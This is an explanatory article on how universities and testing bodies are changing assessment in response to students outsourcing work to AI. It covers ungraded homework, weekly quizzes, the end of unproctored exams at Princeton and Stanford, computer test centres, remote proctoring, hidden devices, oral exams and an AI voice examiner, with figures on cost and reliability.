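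In the earlier example, this gives full credit to both the student who worked for six hours and the classmate who used a chatbot, which closes the five-point gap between them. The honest student can also hand in a failed proof without losing points, so the teacher can see where it went wrong. But the classmate can still earn the credit with an answer copied from a model and save nearly six hours. Borcherds calls this approach "not a very good system" but has no better one.

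The Chinese results suggest that removing marks will have a limited effect on how often pupils outsource homework to AI. College admission there depends entirely on the entrance exam, so a high homework score did not directly help a pupil get in. Most AI users still seem to have outsourced their homework. Some may have wanted to avoid criticism from their teachers, who did see the scores, but a tired teenager has a reason to save 20 minutes per assignment even if nobody records the result.

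Lecturers who stop giving marks for homework also risk students not doing it, as happened with the engineering problem sheets at Strathclyde. Compulsory sheets and peer assessment solved the problem there, but a model can now complete a compulsory sheet. Instead of exchanging finished answers, students could, for example, explain a solution to a classmate in person.

Moving all the marks to a final exam would also let students put off the work and cram. They may pass but remember little by the next course.

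### Short supervised tests during the term

*COLLEGE and PWR implement new policies* (Weiner, 2026) describes changes to Stanford's compulsory programme in civic, liberal and global education. When staff asked students on one of the programme's courses how to reduce AI use, the students requested "low-stakes, understanding checks every week" so that they could show they had been doing the work, according to Jay Hamilton, the vice provost for undergraduate education. Another course in the programme now has reading quizzes to check that students have read the original texts and not only AI summaries. Hamilton said that many Stanford classes are now likely to have a quiz in the first five minutes.

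Hamilton also said that students' problem-set scores had risen while their final exam scores had dipped, the same pattern as in China. Weiner's article gives no figures, and the quizzes are too new to show whether they help. But the students' request suggests that some of them want a reason to do the reading and a chance to get credit for it.

There is good evidence that such tests also teach. In a review of learning techniques, John Dunlosky and colleagues concluded that practice testing, which includes exercises like homework, is among the most effective and improves performance substantially more than spending the same time on other study. Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke found that taking memory tests improves long-term retention. Recalling something takes more effort than rereading it, which is why it works better and why students tend to avoid it. A quiz in class makes them do at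 least a few minutes of recall without a model.

A few minutes of quizzes a week can't replace hours of homework. A student who recalls the definition of a continuous function in a quiz hasn't practised working on a proof for an evening. Quizzes also encourage students to study whatever is quick to test. A reading quiz that asks for names and dates rewards a student who memorised an AI summary on the way to class. A question about which of two passages better supports the author's claim, and why, is harder to prepare for that way.

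Regular supervised tests aren't enough on their own either, since the Chinese pupils sat them every month and their marks still fell. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that nobody reacted strongly because each teacher saw only one subject, where a fall of that size wasn't very unusual, and pupils who fell behind may not have suspected AI. A weekly quiz on the same material as the homework could make the connection clearer. A student who hands in a perfect problem set on Monday and can't solve a slightly altered version of one problem on Thursday finds out that the homework didn't teach them how to solve it, which an exam mark a month later might not reveal. Nobody in the Chinese study tested this, so it remains a reasonable guess.

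The quizzes have to count toward the grade, or students may not prepare, but their weight can be small. If ten quizzes are worth 2% each, a student who does badly on one loses at most two points. The bigger problem is staff time. A course with 300 students and ten quizzes produces 3,000 papers, which take 50 hours to mark at a minute each. If the quizzes carried no marks, students could mark their own in class from a displayed solution, but they would have less reason to prepare.

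### The case for keeping coursework

In November 2026 the Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, published advice on AI that The Guardian summarised as a call for a return to traditional exams. In *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, Rust (2026) objects that this summary misrepresents the advice. The regulator said that secure assessments designed to prevent AI use will often be the most effective, but also recommended innovative assessments that resemble real-world work and make responsible use of AI. Rust thinks that abandoning coursework to keep AI out would lose decades of progress in assessment.

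Rust is right that supervised exams can't do everything coursework does. An essay gives students practice in research and rewriting, and a tutor can comment on a draft in time for them to improve it. Five-minute quizzes offer nothing comparable, and comments on a final exam come too late to help.

This is a strong reason to keep setting essays, but a weaker reason to make them count for much of the grade. The tutor's comments help only if they concern the student's own thinking, and students have more reason to submit a model's output when the essay counts for a lot. Some students may still not write at all without marks. A department could require the essay for a little credit, comment on it in full, and then ask about its argument in a supervised test. Students who had worked out the argument themselves would be better prepared for the test, so the time they spent on the essay would no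 longer put them at a disadvantage.

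## Written exams under supervision, and how well they exclude models

If students can use a model during a supervised test, the test doesn't reward those who did their own thinking. Premise 4 of the argument is that supervision can keep models out well enough for this. Whether it does depends on the room, because a student with a phone in a lecture theatre can use the same models as a student at home.

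| Setting | What stops a student using a model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A rule against AI, with nobody watching | Honesty, and the risk that classmates will report it | Anyone willing to break the rule can do so |
| A watched room, with phones in pockets or bags | The risk that an invigilator will notice | Brief use that the invigilator misses |
| A watched room, with personal devices stored elsewhere | Having no device | Devices that staff fail to find |
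| The same room, with the institution's own computers on a restricted network | Having no device, and a computer that can't reach a model | Hidden devices, and mistakes in setting up the computers |

Cheating gets harder further down the table but never becomes impossible. A weekly quiz worth 2% of a grade may need only the second setting, while a pharmacist licensing exam should use the third or fourth.

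### Princeton and Stanford give up unwatched exams

Until this year Princeton University left its in-class exams unsupervised. Under an honour code dating from 1893, students signed a pledge that they hadn't cheated and had a duty to report anyone who had. Faculty rules banned proctors, the American term for invigilators. *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* (Jarrett and Gordin, 2026), the deans' proposal to end the ban, explains why the system had stopped working. AI on a small device is hard for other students to spot. Students also feared that classmates would shame them on social media for reporting, so many reports were anonymous and difficult to follow up. Instructors had also converted many take-home exams into in-class ones, so more exams depended on the honour system.

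Few of the 501 graduating seniors surveyed in 2025 had reported another student. According to AACRAO's *Princeton introduces proctoring, changing century-old honor code*, a reprint of an Inside Higher Ed article, 45% knew of a violation and had chosen not to report it, while 0.4%, or about two people, had reported one. Thirty percent admitted to cheating at least once.

The faculty approved the change on 11 May 2026 with one vote against, and the new rule took effect on 1 July. Instructors now stay in the room as witnesses. They don't interfere with students during the exam, but they write down anything suspicious and report it to the student-run Honor Committee, which still decides the case. Jarrett and Gordin expect this to deter some cheating, though not end it, and to reduce both wrongful findings and missed cases.

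Students were more divided than the proposal suggested when it said that a majority favoured proctoring or were indifferent. *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (Bonette, 2026) reports a survey of 806 students in which 50.1% were in favour and 44.9% against. Opponents mostly argued that students should behave honourably and that they and the faculty should trust each other. In a guest essay for The Daily Princetonian, *Can honor survive the 21st century?* (2026), Frank Strasburger told students that the main issue was "what kind of community you are willing to live in." Murphy Sewall, a graduate who taught at public universities for 40 years, wrote that students cheat because of stress and that Princeton should redesign its assessments instead of proctoring exams.

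The loss of trust is a real harm, and some graduates clearly feel it. But the old system also depended on students informing on their friends, which they had almost entirely stopped doing. Better questions might reduce the temptation to cheat, but they wouldn't help an honest student whose neighbour has a phone. The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (2026) appeared in September, as the proctors returned. A rise in cases could mean more cheating or more reporting, so it will take several years of proctored exams to see what effect proctoring has had.

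Stanford University took longer to adopt a milder rule. Its honour code, which students wrote in 1921, relied on them to hold one another accountable and didn't allow instructors to proctor exams. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to begin exam proctoring following pilot program* (2026) says that students reported two of the 136 violations in 2018–19 and none of the 393 in 2020–21, during the pandemic.

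Students largely opposed proctoring when Stanford's faculty first moved to allow it in 2023. Some feared that unconscious bias would lead proctors to watch Black and brown students more closely. A pilot began the following year. Stanford University's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026) reports that the Faculty Senate approved the change unanimously in April 2026, after both student governing bodies had voted for it. Instructors in the pilot said that proctoring helped them assess learning and reduced students' frustration, but these impressions don't measure cheating. Since 1 September, instructors have been allowed, but not required, to proctor in-person exams.

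Other colleges have reached different decisions. Dartmouth has let instructors proctor since June 2024, while a college-wide proposal at Middlebury failed in December 2025. Dartmouth's *Exams and Proctoring* cites surveys and field experiments in which students were more likely to cheat when nobody was watching.

Tricia Bertram Gallant, who runs the academic integrity office and testing centre at the University of California, San Diego, calls proctoring a "medium-security" measure. A proctor can check everyone's identity and watch for phones and smart glasses in a class of 30, but even checking identity cards is very difficult with 600 students and ten minutes between classes.

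### Handwritten exams in a hall

The traditional exam needs the least technology. The University of Rochester's *Proctoring Guidelines* tell proctors to have students turn off their devices and put them in closed bags with their notes, or somewhere else out of sight. Students then copy out an honour pledge by hand. Proctors stay in the room and actively monitor the class. If the instructor allows calculators without specifying a type, proctors should permit only the most basic ones. Princeton also has students sit in alternate seats where possible, away from the people they studied with.

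Supervised exams on paper suit proofs, derivations, diagrams, translations and short arguments. Paper can't connect to anything, so staff have to worry only about what students bring in. A phone in a closed bag is still within reach, so a locker outside the room is safer.

Most of the work has to be repeated for every exam. The department has to find a large room, print the papers, arrange extra sittings for students who are ill or have a clash, and mark everything by hand. Marking 300 scripts at 15 minutes each takes 75 hours. Some Stanford faculty asked how proctoring would work with the classrooms they had, and the university is considering evening sittings for large exams. Students who can't write quickly by hand need other arrangements, which require more rooms and staff.

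Returning to paper exams can also bring back problems teachers had tried to avoid. Micki McElya, a historian at the University of Connecticut, gave up exams before the pandemic because students focused on memorising. She set online worksheets instead until she noticed more AI-written work, and returned to in-person exams in autumn 2025, according to The Daily Campus' *AI usage at UConn prompts changes in how professors administer exams*. She still values critical skills over memorised facts, so her exams have to test more than recall.

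### Essays written in class over several sessions

Students can write a supervised essay over several class periods. A history teacher could announce a broad topic and a reading list two weeks ahead and let students prepare one handwritten page of notes. They would then write for 50 minutes in each of three classes, using the third to revise. The teacher would check the notes at the door and collect both notes and drafts after every class, so that nobody could take the essay home and replace it.

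Spreading written work over three supervised classes gives students time to notice a weak paragraph and rewrite it, which a single exam rarely does. It suits subjects where the grade should reflect extended writing. But it takes three classes away from teaching, a tenth of a 30-class course, and a student who misses one needs a supervised replacement.

The gaps between sessions are the main weakness. A student who knows the exact question can have a model write the next part of the argument, then memorise the outline overnight. The page of notes may also contain a model's thesis. The pupils who memorised prepared texts for England's controlled assessments did much the same without AI. The teacher can limit the problem by keeping the exact question secret until the first session and handing out a new source in the second, which students have to use against their own argument. The finished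 essay is then good evidence that students can write, revise and respond to unfamiliar material, but weaker evidence that they thought of the original thesis themselves.

### Open-book exams with printed material only

In an open-book exam on paper, students can bring textbooks, articles or their own notes, but nothing electronic. The teacher publishes a list of permitted material in advance, and invigilators check what students have brought as they arrive. A simpler version allows only a single page of notes. Stephen Stifano, who teaches communications at the University of Connecticut, allows one handwritten page to preserve something of the open-book exams he set during the pandemic.

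Peter Turchi, a former professor of aerospace engineering, wrote in a letter responding to Bonette's article that he let large classes use books and notes in exams. Students with a good memory for complicated formulas then had no advantage over the others, and secretly looking something up no longer mattered. That worked when students could only look up formulas, but a student who secretly consults a model can get the whole solution, so an open-book exam now needs as much supervision as a closed-book one.

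Open-book exams suit subjects in which the skill lies in choosing and applying a method. Allowing only printed materials would have let the Norwegian students keep their textbooks without giving them access to AI. But students can also print AI-written essays, and if the questions are predictable, some will bring a folder of them and copy out the closest one. Basing the questions on an unseen case or data set makes those essays much less useful. Giving every student the same printed pack also avoids the problem, and spares staff from inspecting hundreds of folders.

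### Exams on locked-down computers

Many students now write much faster on a keyboard than by hand, and programming students need to run their code. Lockdown software lets them take the exam on a computer while blocking other programs and websites. The student opens the exam in a special browser, which takes over the screen until they submit. Some products also record video.

Kathryn Stoner, a political scientist at Stanford, replaced a take-home midterm with an essay exam on this kind of software because of concerns about AI. The software worked for most of the class, but one student had technical problems and had to handwrite the essay. Any department using such software needs paper, spare computers and a rule about lost time. It also needs enough power sockets, which many old lecture theatres lack.

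University computers are safer for exams than students' own laptops, because staff decide what is on them and what they can connect to. Students can alter their own laptops beforehand, so exam software may not fully control them, and some models can run without a network. In either case, somebody still has to watch the room for phones.

### The test centre at the University of Illinois

Few universities have enough computers for 500 students to take an exam together. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign avoids this problem by having students take exams at different times. Its Computer-Based Testing Facility opened in 2014 with two courses. According to the university's *History*, the facility now has nearly 300 computers and gives more than 200,000 exams a year, operating up to twelve hours a day, seven days a week.

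Students book their own slot, usually within a period of about three days. The centre first allowed five days, but Sosnowski, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Reflections on 10 years of Operating a Computer-based Testing Facility*, found that about 80% of students chose the last day however long the period was. Staff now stagger the last days for different courses. Students check in, put away their devices and sit at a computer with filtered network access. More than 90% of the exams last 50 minutes. The centre supplies calculators, as well as scrap paper in a different colour each session. At a similar centre in San Diego, students can bring in only a physical photo ID and something to write with.

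Students who take an exam on Monday may tell those taking it on Wednesday what was on it. *Every University Should Have a Computer-Based Testing Facility* (Zilles, West and colleagues, 2019) describes how the centre reduces this risk. Instructors write question generators, short programs that produce many versions of a problem. A mechanics generator might give each student a beam of a different length with a different load. The exam software also draws each question from a pool of alternatives. With ten questions and three alternatives for each, there are 3^10, or 59,049, possible combinations, even before the numbers are varied. A student could still learn all 30 problems from friends, but because the numbers change, the student would have to learn how to solve them. A study at the centre found that pools of two to four problems with random numbers made the advantage from collusion statistically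 insignificant.

Running the centre took about 60 part-time student workers and four full-time staff in 2024. Two proctors can manage up to about 100 seats, and the centre uses two even in small rooms in case one is ill or a problem arises. Proctoring therefore costs $1.21 per student-hour in a room with 33 seats but 40 cents in one with 100. The total is about $2 per student for each exam. An earlier estimate of one to two dollars excluded space and utilities, so a university that has to build or rent rooms will pay more. Ten computer-marked quizzes for a course of 300 students would cost about $6,000.

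Since 2018, fewer than one booking in 2,000 has led to an actionable case of cheating, and nearly all the cases involved a phone, a smartwatch or unauthorised notes. The figure is encouraging, but it excludes undetected cheating, which the centre has had. Proctors once discovered that students were copying material onto their scrap paper during check-in, so the centre now bans writing before the exam starts. After a growing number of cases involving toilet breaks, it also stopped letting students return to a 50-minute exam once they had left, and the number who left fell by more than 80%. The rule closes a serious gap, though some students will need a medical exemption.

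### What changed in the Illinois courses

Two before-and-after comparisons suggest that the centre also helped students learn. In a second-year course on the mechanics of materials, the instructor replaced two long paper midterms with five 50-minute computer exams, each with a second version that students could take the following week. Zilles and colleagues report that, on a paper final identical to the previous year's, the share of A grades doubled and the share of D and F grades fell by more than half.

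Students in a third-year programming course still did their eleven assignments at home, but for four of these, they went to the centre and rewrote a randomly chosen fifth of the program instead of handing it in. The midterms also moved to the centre, and failures on the final fell substantially. This arrangement is especially useful now because the instructor doesn't need to know whether a model helped with the assignment. A student who had copied the program without understanding it would have trouble rewriting an unpredictable part.

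Each comparison involved only two groups of students from different years, so one group may have been stronger. The courses also changed several things at once, and much of the gain probably came from more frequent tests and second chances. A university could offer both with paper exams, but that would take far more staff time.

The centre suits problems that a computer can mark, such as calculations, graphs and code. Instructors have to write the generators first, which takes more work than setting a single paper exam and is worthwhile only for large classes or repeated use. Engineering students complained about losing the marks that a human would give for a correct method with a wrong final answer. Zilles and colleagues recommend that people continue to mark open-ended work. They helped to create the centre and are enthusiastic about it, but over four semesters 90% of courses used it again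 the next time they ran.

Other universities have copied the approach. The University of California, Berkeley, began with one course of about 230 students in 2023 and opened a centre with 100 seats on 31 August 2026. Armando Fox, who helps lead the project, reports in *Computer-Based Testing at UC Berkeley* that it had already scheduled nearly 40,000 student-hours of exams for the autumn. He and Craig Zilles argue that computers are far better than "blue books", the booklets American students use for handwritten exams.

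That is a strong argument for programming, where writing code on paper is artificial and marking it is slow. It is weaker for history, because somebody still has to read the essays. But Fox says that when students come at different times, they can't get questions answered during the exam or use paper note sheets, and every slot has to be the same length. A teacher who wants a printed open-book exam will find an ordinary hall easier.

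### Watching students at home

Remote proctoring lets a student take the exam at home under observation. *Examining the Examiners* (2021), a study of students' views on privacy and security, describes services that use browser plugins or separate software to watch students and verify their identity. Typically the student installs the software, holds an identity card to the webcam and uses it to show the room. The software then blocks other programs and records the screen, the student's face and sometimes eye movements. A person may watch live, or the software may flag unusual moments for later review. In autumn 2020 the Illinois centre moved its proctors online and had 75 of them watching students by video, according to The Daily Illini's *University proctoring facility reaches hiring goal; Proctorio draws continued resistance* (2020).

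There is little evidence that supervision keeps models out of written exams. In one study described in *Examining the Examiners*, unmonitored students took longer and thought they had more chance to cheat, but their scores didn't differ significantly from those of monitored students. *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (2023) cites another in which students generally did better in person than on the same exam with remote proctoring. If the remote students were cheating a lot, it didn't help them enough to outscore the in-person students. Technical problems or the feeling of being watched may also have distracted them.

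Comparisons of marks can't show how much misconduct the software detects. To test this directly, researchers would ask some volunteers to cheat in agreed ways, mix them with honest candidates and count how many of each group the reviewers flagged. The studies above didn't do this. They also provide little evidence about language models, which can now answer the questions in the time a student once needed to search for a web page.

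Remote exams are hard to supervise mainly because the student controls the room. A webcam shows only part of it, and Holly Tatum, an expert in academic integrity at Randolph College, says that students have found ways around scans, eye tracking and locked browsers. A live proctor can ask to see more of the room, but can closely watch only a limited number of screens.

Remote proctoring also requires students to let a university or company look into their homes. In 2020, students at Illinois called on their university to drop the proctoring company Proctorio. In 2022, a federal court in Ohio ruled in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* that scanning a student's bedroom before an exam was an unreasonable search.

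Automatic flags can be unfair as well. In a 2022 study of one automated system, Deborah Yoder-Himes and colleagues found that it flagged students with darker skin more often than others. Software that treats looking away as suspicious may also flag students who have a tic or who glance toward a child in the next room. Somebody should review each flag before accusing anyone, but a reviewer who sees only flagged clips will look much harder at some students than others. Human proctors in a hall can be biased too, as Stanford's students feared, though they see the whole class.

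### Accountancy and law admissions return to test centres

Two large testing bodies have largely abandoned remote exams. One is ACCA, a global body for accountants, which stopped selling places for remote versions of its on-demand exams on 4 November 2025 and moved its scheduled exams to centres from March 2026. It makes exceptions for countries where it has no centre and for one diploma in sustainability. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* cite concern about security "as technology evolves", without mentioning AI. Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards* reports the view of ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, that online safeguards can't keep up with sophisticated cheating, particularly when it involves AI. Most ACCA students already took their exams at a centre, which made the decision easier.

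The LSAT, the main admission test for American law schools, has required nearly everyone to take it at a test centre since August 2026. Candidates can still apply to take it remotely if they have a medical need that a centre can't meet, or live more than 180 miles or three hours away. Krinsky, in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*, says a human proctor will watch these candidates in real time, with extra security.

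The Law School Admission Council, which runs the LSAT, can hold back a candidate's score while it investigates a suspected problem. Remote candidates made up about 40% of the total but most of the held scores, according to Krinsky in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*. If they accounted for just over half of the held scores, a remote candidate was about one and a half times as likely to have a score held as someone at a test centre. A hold isn't proof of cheating, and remote exams may give the council more reasons to investigate, but the difference still suggests that results from home were harder to trust.

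The council's announcements don't mention AI either. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the change to cheating in mainland China the year before. FindLaw reports that cheating services there used software to bypass security and let other people take the test for candidates. The LSAT is therefore evidence that remote exams are hard to secure in general, and AI is one more reason for concern. Test centres also have to deal with impostors, and Krinsky calls the centres "not a panacea".

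### Phones, cameras and smart glasses

Someone with a hidden device can cheat on every form of written exam described here. *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026) describes ordinary-looking calculators that contain a camera and generative AI, and glasses that can supply answers without the professor noticing. The headline of a 2026 Times Higher Education article makes the broader claim that *In-person classes aren't safe from the AI cheating boom*.

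Calculators are the easiest to deal with, because the university can provide its own. They have to be decent, though, and Illinois replaced its stock in 2023 after complaints that the old ones might be lowering students' marks. Phones and watches can go in lockers outside the room, with proctors and security cameras placed to cover every desk.

A university can ban smart glasses, but they are harder to exclude because many students need ordinary glasses to read the paper. Staff can inspect frames when they check identity, but this takes time and will catch fewer devices as manufacturers make them look more ordinary. Searching students or using metal detectors might be reasonable for a licensing exam, though hearing aids and insulin pumps would need careful handling. Most people would find such measures excessive for a first-year test. Jamming phone signals is illegal in the United States.

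The choice of questions can also make a hidden device less useful. A student needs to receive only a single letter to answer a multiple-choice question, but must receive and copy much more to write a proof or an argument about two printed sources. Giving neighbours different versions of the exam helps prevent them from copying each other, but does not help against a device that can read whichever version is on the desk.

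These gaps matter less than they might seem for an ordinary course grade. At home, a student can use a model in private with almost no effort. In a well-run exam room, the same student needs special equipment and must use it in front of a witness, risking a serious penalty. Suppose that 30 students in a class of 100 would use a model at home and two would manage it in the exam room. In the exam, 98 of the marks would reflect unaided work, rather than 70, and employers could trust the grade much more.

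Even two cheats could do harm in an exam for a few places at a law school, because each might take a place from an honest candidate. They could do more harm in an exam that licenses people to treat patients. For exams like these, the institution should control the computers as well as the room, check identities properly and have enough proctors to watch everyone. If a script still looks suspicious, an examiner can ask the candidate to explain it in person.

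## Oral exams

An oral examiner can ask about whatever a student's answer left unclear. The website of *Viva*, an oral exam tool from NYU's Stern School of Business, has a good example, recorded with a synthetic student voice. The student's team has built a model that predicts which hospital patients will soon be readmitted, but it flags twice as many patients as the nurses can call. The student suggests calling only those at highest risk. The examiner asks whether a call helps those patients most, and the student realises that some would be readmitted whatever anyone did. The student proposes comparing patients who got a call with similar patients who didn't. After one more question, the student sees that this comparison is misleading because the nurses chose whom to call.

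In a written exam, the marker would have seen only the first answer and had to guess how much the student understood. After three follow-up questions, the examiner knows that this student can spot a biased comparison when prompted but hasn't said how to make a fair one. Perkins describes the signs of understanding as explaining an idea, giving reasons and applying it to a changed case, and a conversation can test all three in a few minutes.

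The examiner's questions can also give away the answer. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, deal with this by giving full credit only for what students volunteer after a general prompt. For example, students get full credit for describing the set-up of the Turing test when asked how it works, but partial credit if they name the participants only when the examiner asks who takes part.

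### The main forms

A stand-alone oral exam replaces a written one. *You won't be able to AI your way through an oral exam* (Gecker, 2026) describes a religious studies professor at Cornell University who holds 30-minute "final conversations" with students. One computing teacher at the workshop that Akbar and colleagues report on gives each student 20 minutes to design an algorithm and prove it correct. The teacher says this is enough time to tell whether the student can do it, but the task covers very little of a syllabus.

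In a defence, students answer questions about work they have already handed in. Chris Schaffer's biomedical engineering students at Cornell hand in problem sets several times a semester and then defend each one for 20 minutes. Schaffer and the teaching assistants grade only the defence. At the University of Pennsylvania, Emily Hammer pairs papers with oral exams in seminars on the Middle East. Hammer forbids students from using AI to write the papers and tells them that the ban can't be enforced, but that defending a paper they didn't write will probably be very stressful.

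*Oral assessment as a safeguard for academic integrity* (Benini, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes a "live review" that the University of Limerick has designed for cases where staff doubt who wrote a student's work. The review carries no mark. Staff ask why the student chose a method, or how the conclusion would change without one of its assumptions, but they don't ask new questions about the topic. Because many students write better than they speak, only a large and consistent gap between the work and the conversation counts against them. Benini and colleagues concede that the method is laborious and not entirely certain.

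A structured professional conversation is an oral exam that imitates a conversation the student will have at work. Another Cornell engineering course gives each of its 180 students a four-minute mock interview, and medical schools question students about clinical cases. Examiners can fairly grade how well students speak in these exams if the job requires speaking well.

In a group oral, several students are examined together. One computing course examines students in groups of three and scores each student out of five. A student who works through the problem without prompting gets five, and one who needs a lot of help from teammates gets one. Another teacher has students work in groups but examines them individually, calling only some of them each week so that everyone has to be ready.

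Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026) reports that business schools in Europe are also switching to oral defences and handwritten assessments. In the ResponseSource press release *AI weakens written assessments, driving a return to live exams*, ten deans explain the change by saying that written work has become an unreliable sign of independent thinking. These sources show what deans want to try, but not yet how well it works.

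### The conversational exam

Barba and Stegner, who teach engineering at George Washington University, give a "conversational exam," a group oral in which students write code while explaining it. They examined 58 students in ten half-hour sessions over two days.

Most of the work came before the exams, when they wrote 30 basic questions and 30 harder ones, each with a one-page marking sheet. The sheet has the solution, a hint for a student who is stuck, an easier version for one who is still stuck after the hint, and a further question for one who finishes quickly. One question asks for a matrix that stretches the x-axis by a factor of 4 and halves the y-axis, and then for its effect on the vector (5, 20), which is (20, 10). A student who answers quickly must also give the matrix that undoes the change.

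Five or six students sit round a table with their laptops, sharing their screens over Zoom. After a short warm-up to check that everything works, each student in turn draws a basic question from a paper bag, reads it aloud and has two minutes to answer, timed with a sandglass. In a second round, the questions are harder and students have three minutes. The lead instructor asks the questions, a second instructor marks and watches the screens, and a teaching assistant keeps time.

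The second instructor rates each answer from 1 to 4 for technical skill (T), conceptual understanding (C), and problem-solving and communication (P):

mark = 10T + 10C + 5P

The student's result is the average of the two marks. Since the lowest rating is 1, a student who can do nothing still gets 25 out of 100.

The class sat the exam twice and averaged about 80%, or a rating of 3.2 out of 4. Barba and Stegner say it was clear who had engaged with the course. That is plausible, but they had no other measure of understanding to compare with the marks. Some students who answered badly thought the random questions unfair. Later groups could also have learned what earlier ones were asked, because 58 students drew from 30 cards in each round.

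Students could also use a language model during the exam to explain an error message or clarify documentation, but not to write code or tell them how to start. An instructor watching six screens can enforce this limit, but nobody can enforce it for homework. A department that wants to certify what students can do unaided could use the same format with the internet switched off.

### What examiners cost

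Examining 200 students for 15 minutes each takes 50 hours. If the examiner needs five more minutes to settle each mark and bring in the next student, the total is about 67 hours, or nearly nine working days. A second examiner doubles the staff time. Checking a tenth of the recordings adds five hours.

Marking 200 essays at 20 minutes each also takes about 67 hours, so an oral that replaces an essay may take no more staff time. Schaffer's defences work this way, because nobody marks the written problem sets. Adding an oral to a marked essay doubles the staff time.

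Essays are much easier to fit into a working week, however. A lecturer can mark six on a train, while each oral needs a room, an examiner and a student at the same time. Spreading the orals over five examiners gets them done in two days but makes the marks less consistent.

| Exam | Students | Time | Examining hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above, one examiner | 200 | 15 minutes each | 50 |
| Cornell mock interviews | 180 | 4 minutes each | 12 |
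| Cornell defences, one round | 70 | 20 minutes each | 23 |
| Conversational exam, three staff | 58 | 30 minutes per group | 15 |

The Cornell totals assume one examiner per student. The conversational exam took only five hours, but with three staff in the room it used about 15 minutes of staff time per student, the same as an individual oral with one examiner. The group format saves the lead instructor's time and takes fewer days. Each student spends only about five minutes answering.

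Some large courses have used teaching assistants to conduct oral exams. According to Akbar and colleagues, a software engineering course with 200 students divided its code reviews among 10 to 15 teaching assistants. The assistants sat in on the first round together and practised on projects from earlier years, then took three or four teams each.

### How far examiners agree

Reliability measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistent a student's mark would be if the questions or the examiner changed. Unstructured orals, in which examiners ask whatever they like, are less reliable than structured orals or multiple-choice tests. *Structured viva validity, reliability, and acceptability as an assessment tool*, a review of exams in the health professions, cites figures of 0.3 to 0.4 for unstructured orals, 0.7 to 0.8 for orals with a structured rating procedure, and usually above 0.8 for multiple-choice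 tests.

Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues (2026), in *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam*, reviewed 102 studies from medicine and related fields. The median reliability of structured orals was 0.75, and reaching 0.80 took between six and ten cases or examiners. A standard formula shows what this means for a shorter exam. If r is the reliability of one question, the reliability of k similar questions is

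kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If eight questions are needed for a reliability of 0.80, r is one third. Two questions then give a reliability of 0.50, and four give 0.67. The conversational exam asked two questions at each sitting. These numbers are only a rough guide because the exam's short programming tasks differ from clinical cases, but they are a good reason not to pass or fail somebody on one brief oral exam.

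Human marking is inconsistent in other assessments too. Challen and Zilles cite a study in which 28 people marked programming assignments with a shared rubric and showed almost no agreement. In a British clinical exam for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass or fail decisions. But a department can give a disputed essay to another marker, which it can do with an oral exam only if the exam was recorded.

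Training and standard questions help examiners agree. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues report that agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.82 after such changes. Examiners don't all have to be specialists. In *Assessment consistency in special care dentistry*, non-specialists using a structured oral reliably distinguished performances that the researchers had set at different levels. That is encouraging for courses that rely on teaching assistants, although distinguishing prepared performances is easier than deciding whether a real student has passed.

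Using a common question bank makes the exam more equal, but questions can leak. One teacher at the computing workshop publishes the questions in advance, reasoning that a memorised answer can be noticed in conversation. Other teachers suggested recording sessions with students' consent and withholding all grades until everyone has finished.

### Accent, gender, confidence and disability

Oral exams can't be anonymised the way written scripts can, because the examiner sees and hears the candidate. The University of Sussex's *Oral assessment* warns staff that a student's articulateness or shyness can bias the mark. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues found that women sometimes got lower marks, which the researchers attribute to bias, and that structured formats reduced the difference. Standardisation also narrowed racial disparities in grading. The researchers also list language barriers as a problem,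 but there is much less evidence on accent than on disagreement between examiners.

Confidence in an oral exam comes partly from practice. Wright and Ji (2026), in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, point out that some students arrive already knowing how academic conversation works, so an examiner who rewards confidence may be rewarding their schooling. They quote Marion Heron of the University of Surrey, who says of departments that have introduced orals, "They're assessing it, but they're not teaching it."

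About one adult in a hundred stammers. Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence*, objects to marking schemes that reward "confident delivery" or a prompt response, because a silent block doesn't indicate what the student knows. In Messick's terms, these schemes add construct-irrelevant variance unless the course aims to assess public speaking. Deleting the phrases has no downside. Extra time is less useful, because it doesn't release a block or reduce the pressure of performing live.

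Hurst also recommends recorded presentations followed by questions that students answer later. A model can write both the script and the answers, so this format would not keep AI out, although Hurst thinks it would. A teacher at the computing workshop found students using AI to script video assignments. Typing answers to an examiner's follow-up questions in a supervised room would help a student who stammers and still keep AI out.

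Even an ordinary adjustment like extra time is awkward when students are examined in a group. Barba and Stegner wanted to hide who was entitled to extra time, so they used the same timer for everyone and discreetly watched those students for another minute or two. One student complained and wanted to see the extra time. For the second exam, they had to get each student with extra time to agree to a visibly different timer.

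Practice rounds are among the more promising remedies. In the medical studies, pass rates rose from 75% to 100% over repeated orals, though students may also have learned more medicine in between. A short ungraded oral early in the term would at least let every student try the format before a graded exam, which should also ease some of the anxiety.

### An AI examiner at NYU Stern

If a machine could ask the questions, oral exams would take almost no examiner time. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes using one for the final exam of an undergraduate course on managing AI products. Students logged in from home at any time within nine days and recorded themselves on a webcam. A synthetic voice asked them about their own project and then about a case from the course.

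| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 36 | 37 |
| Average length | 22 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Grading cost per exam | $0.29 | $0.96 |
| "Tested actual understanding" | 70% | 66% |
| More stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |
| Would prefer an AI oral | 13% | 25% |
| Would prefer a written exam | 57% | 53% |

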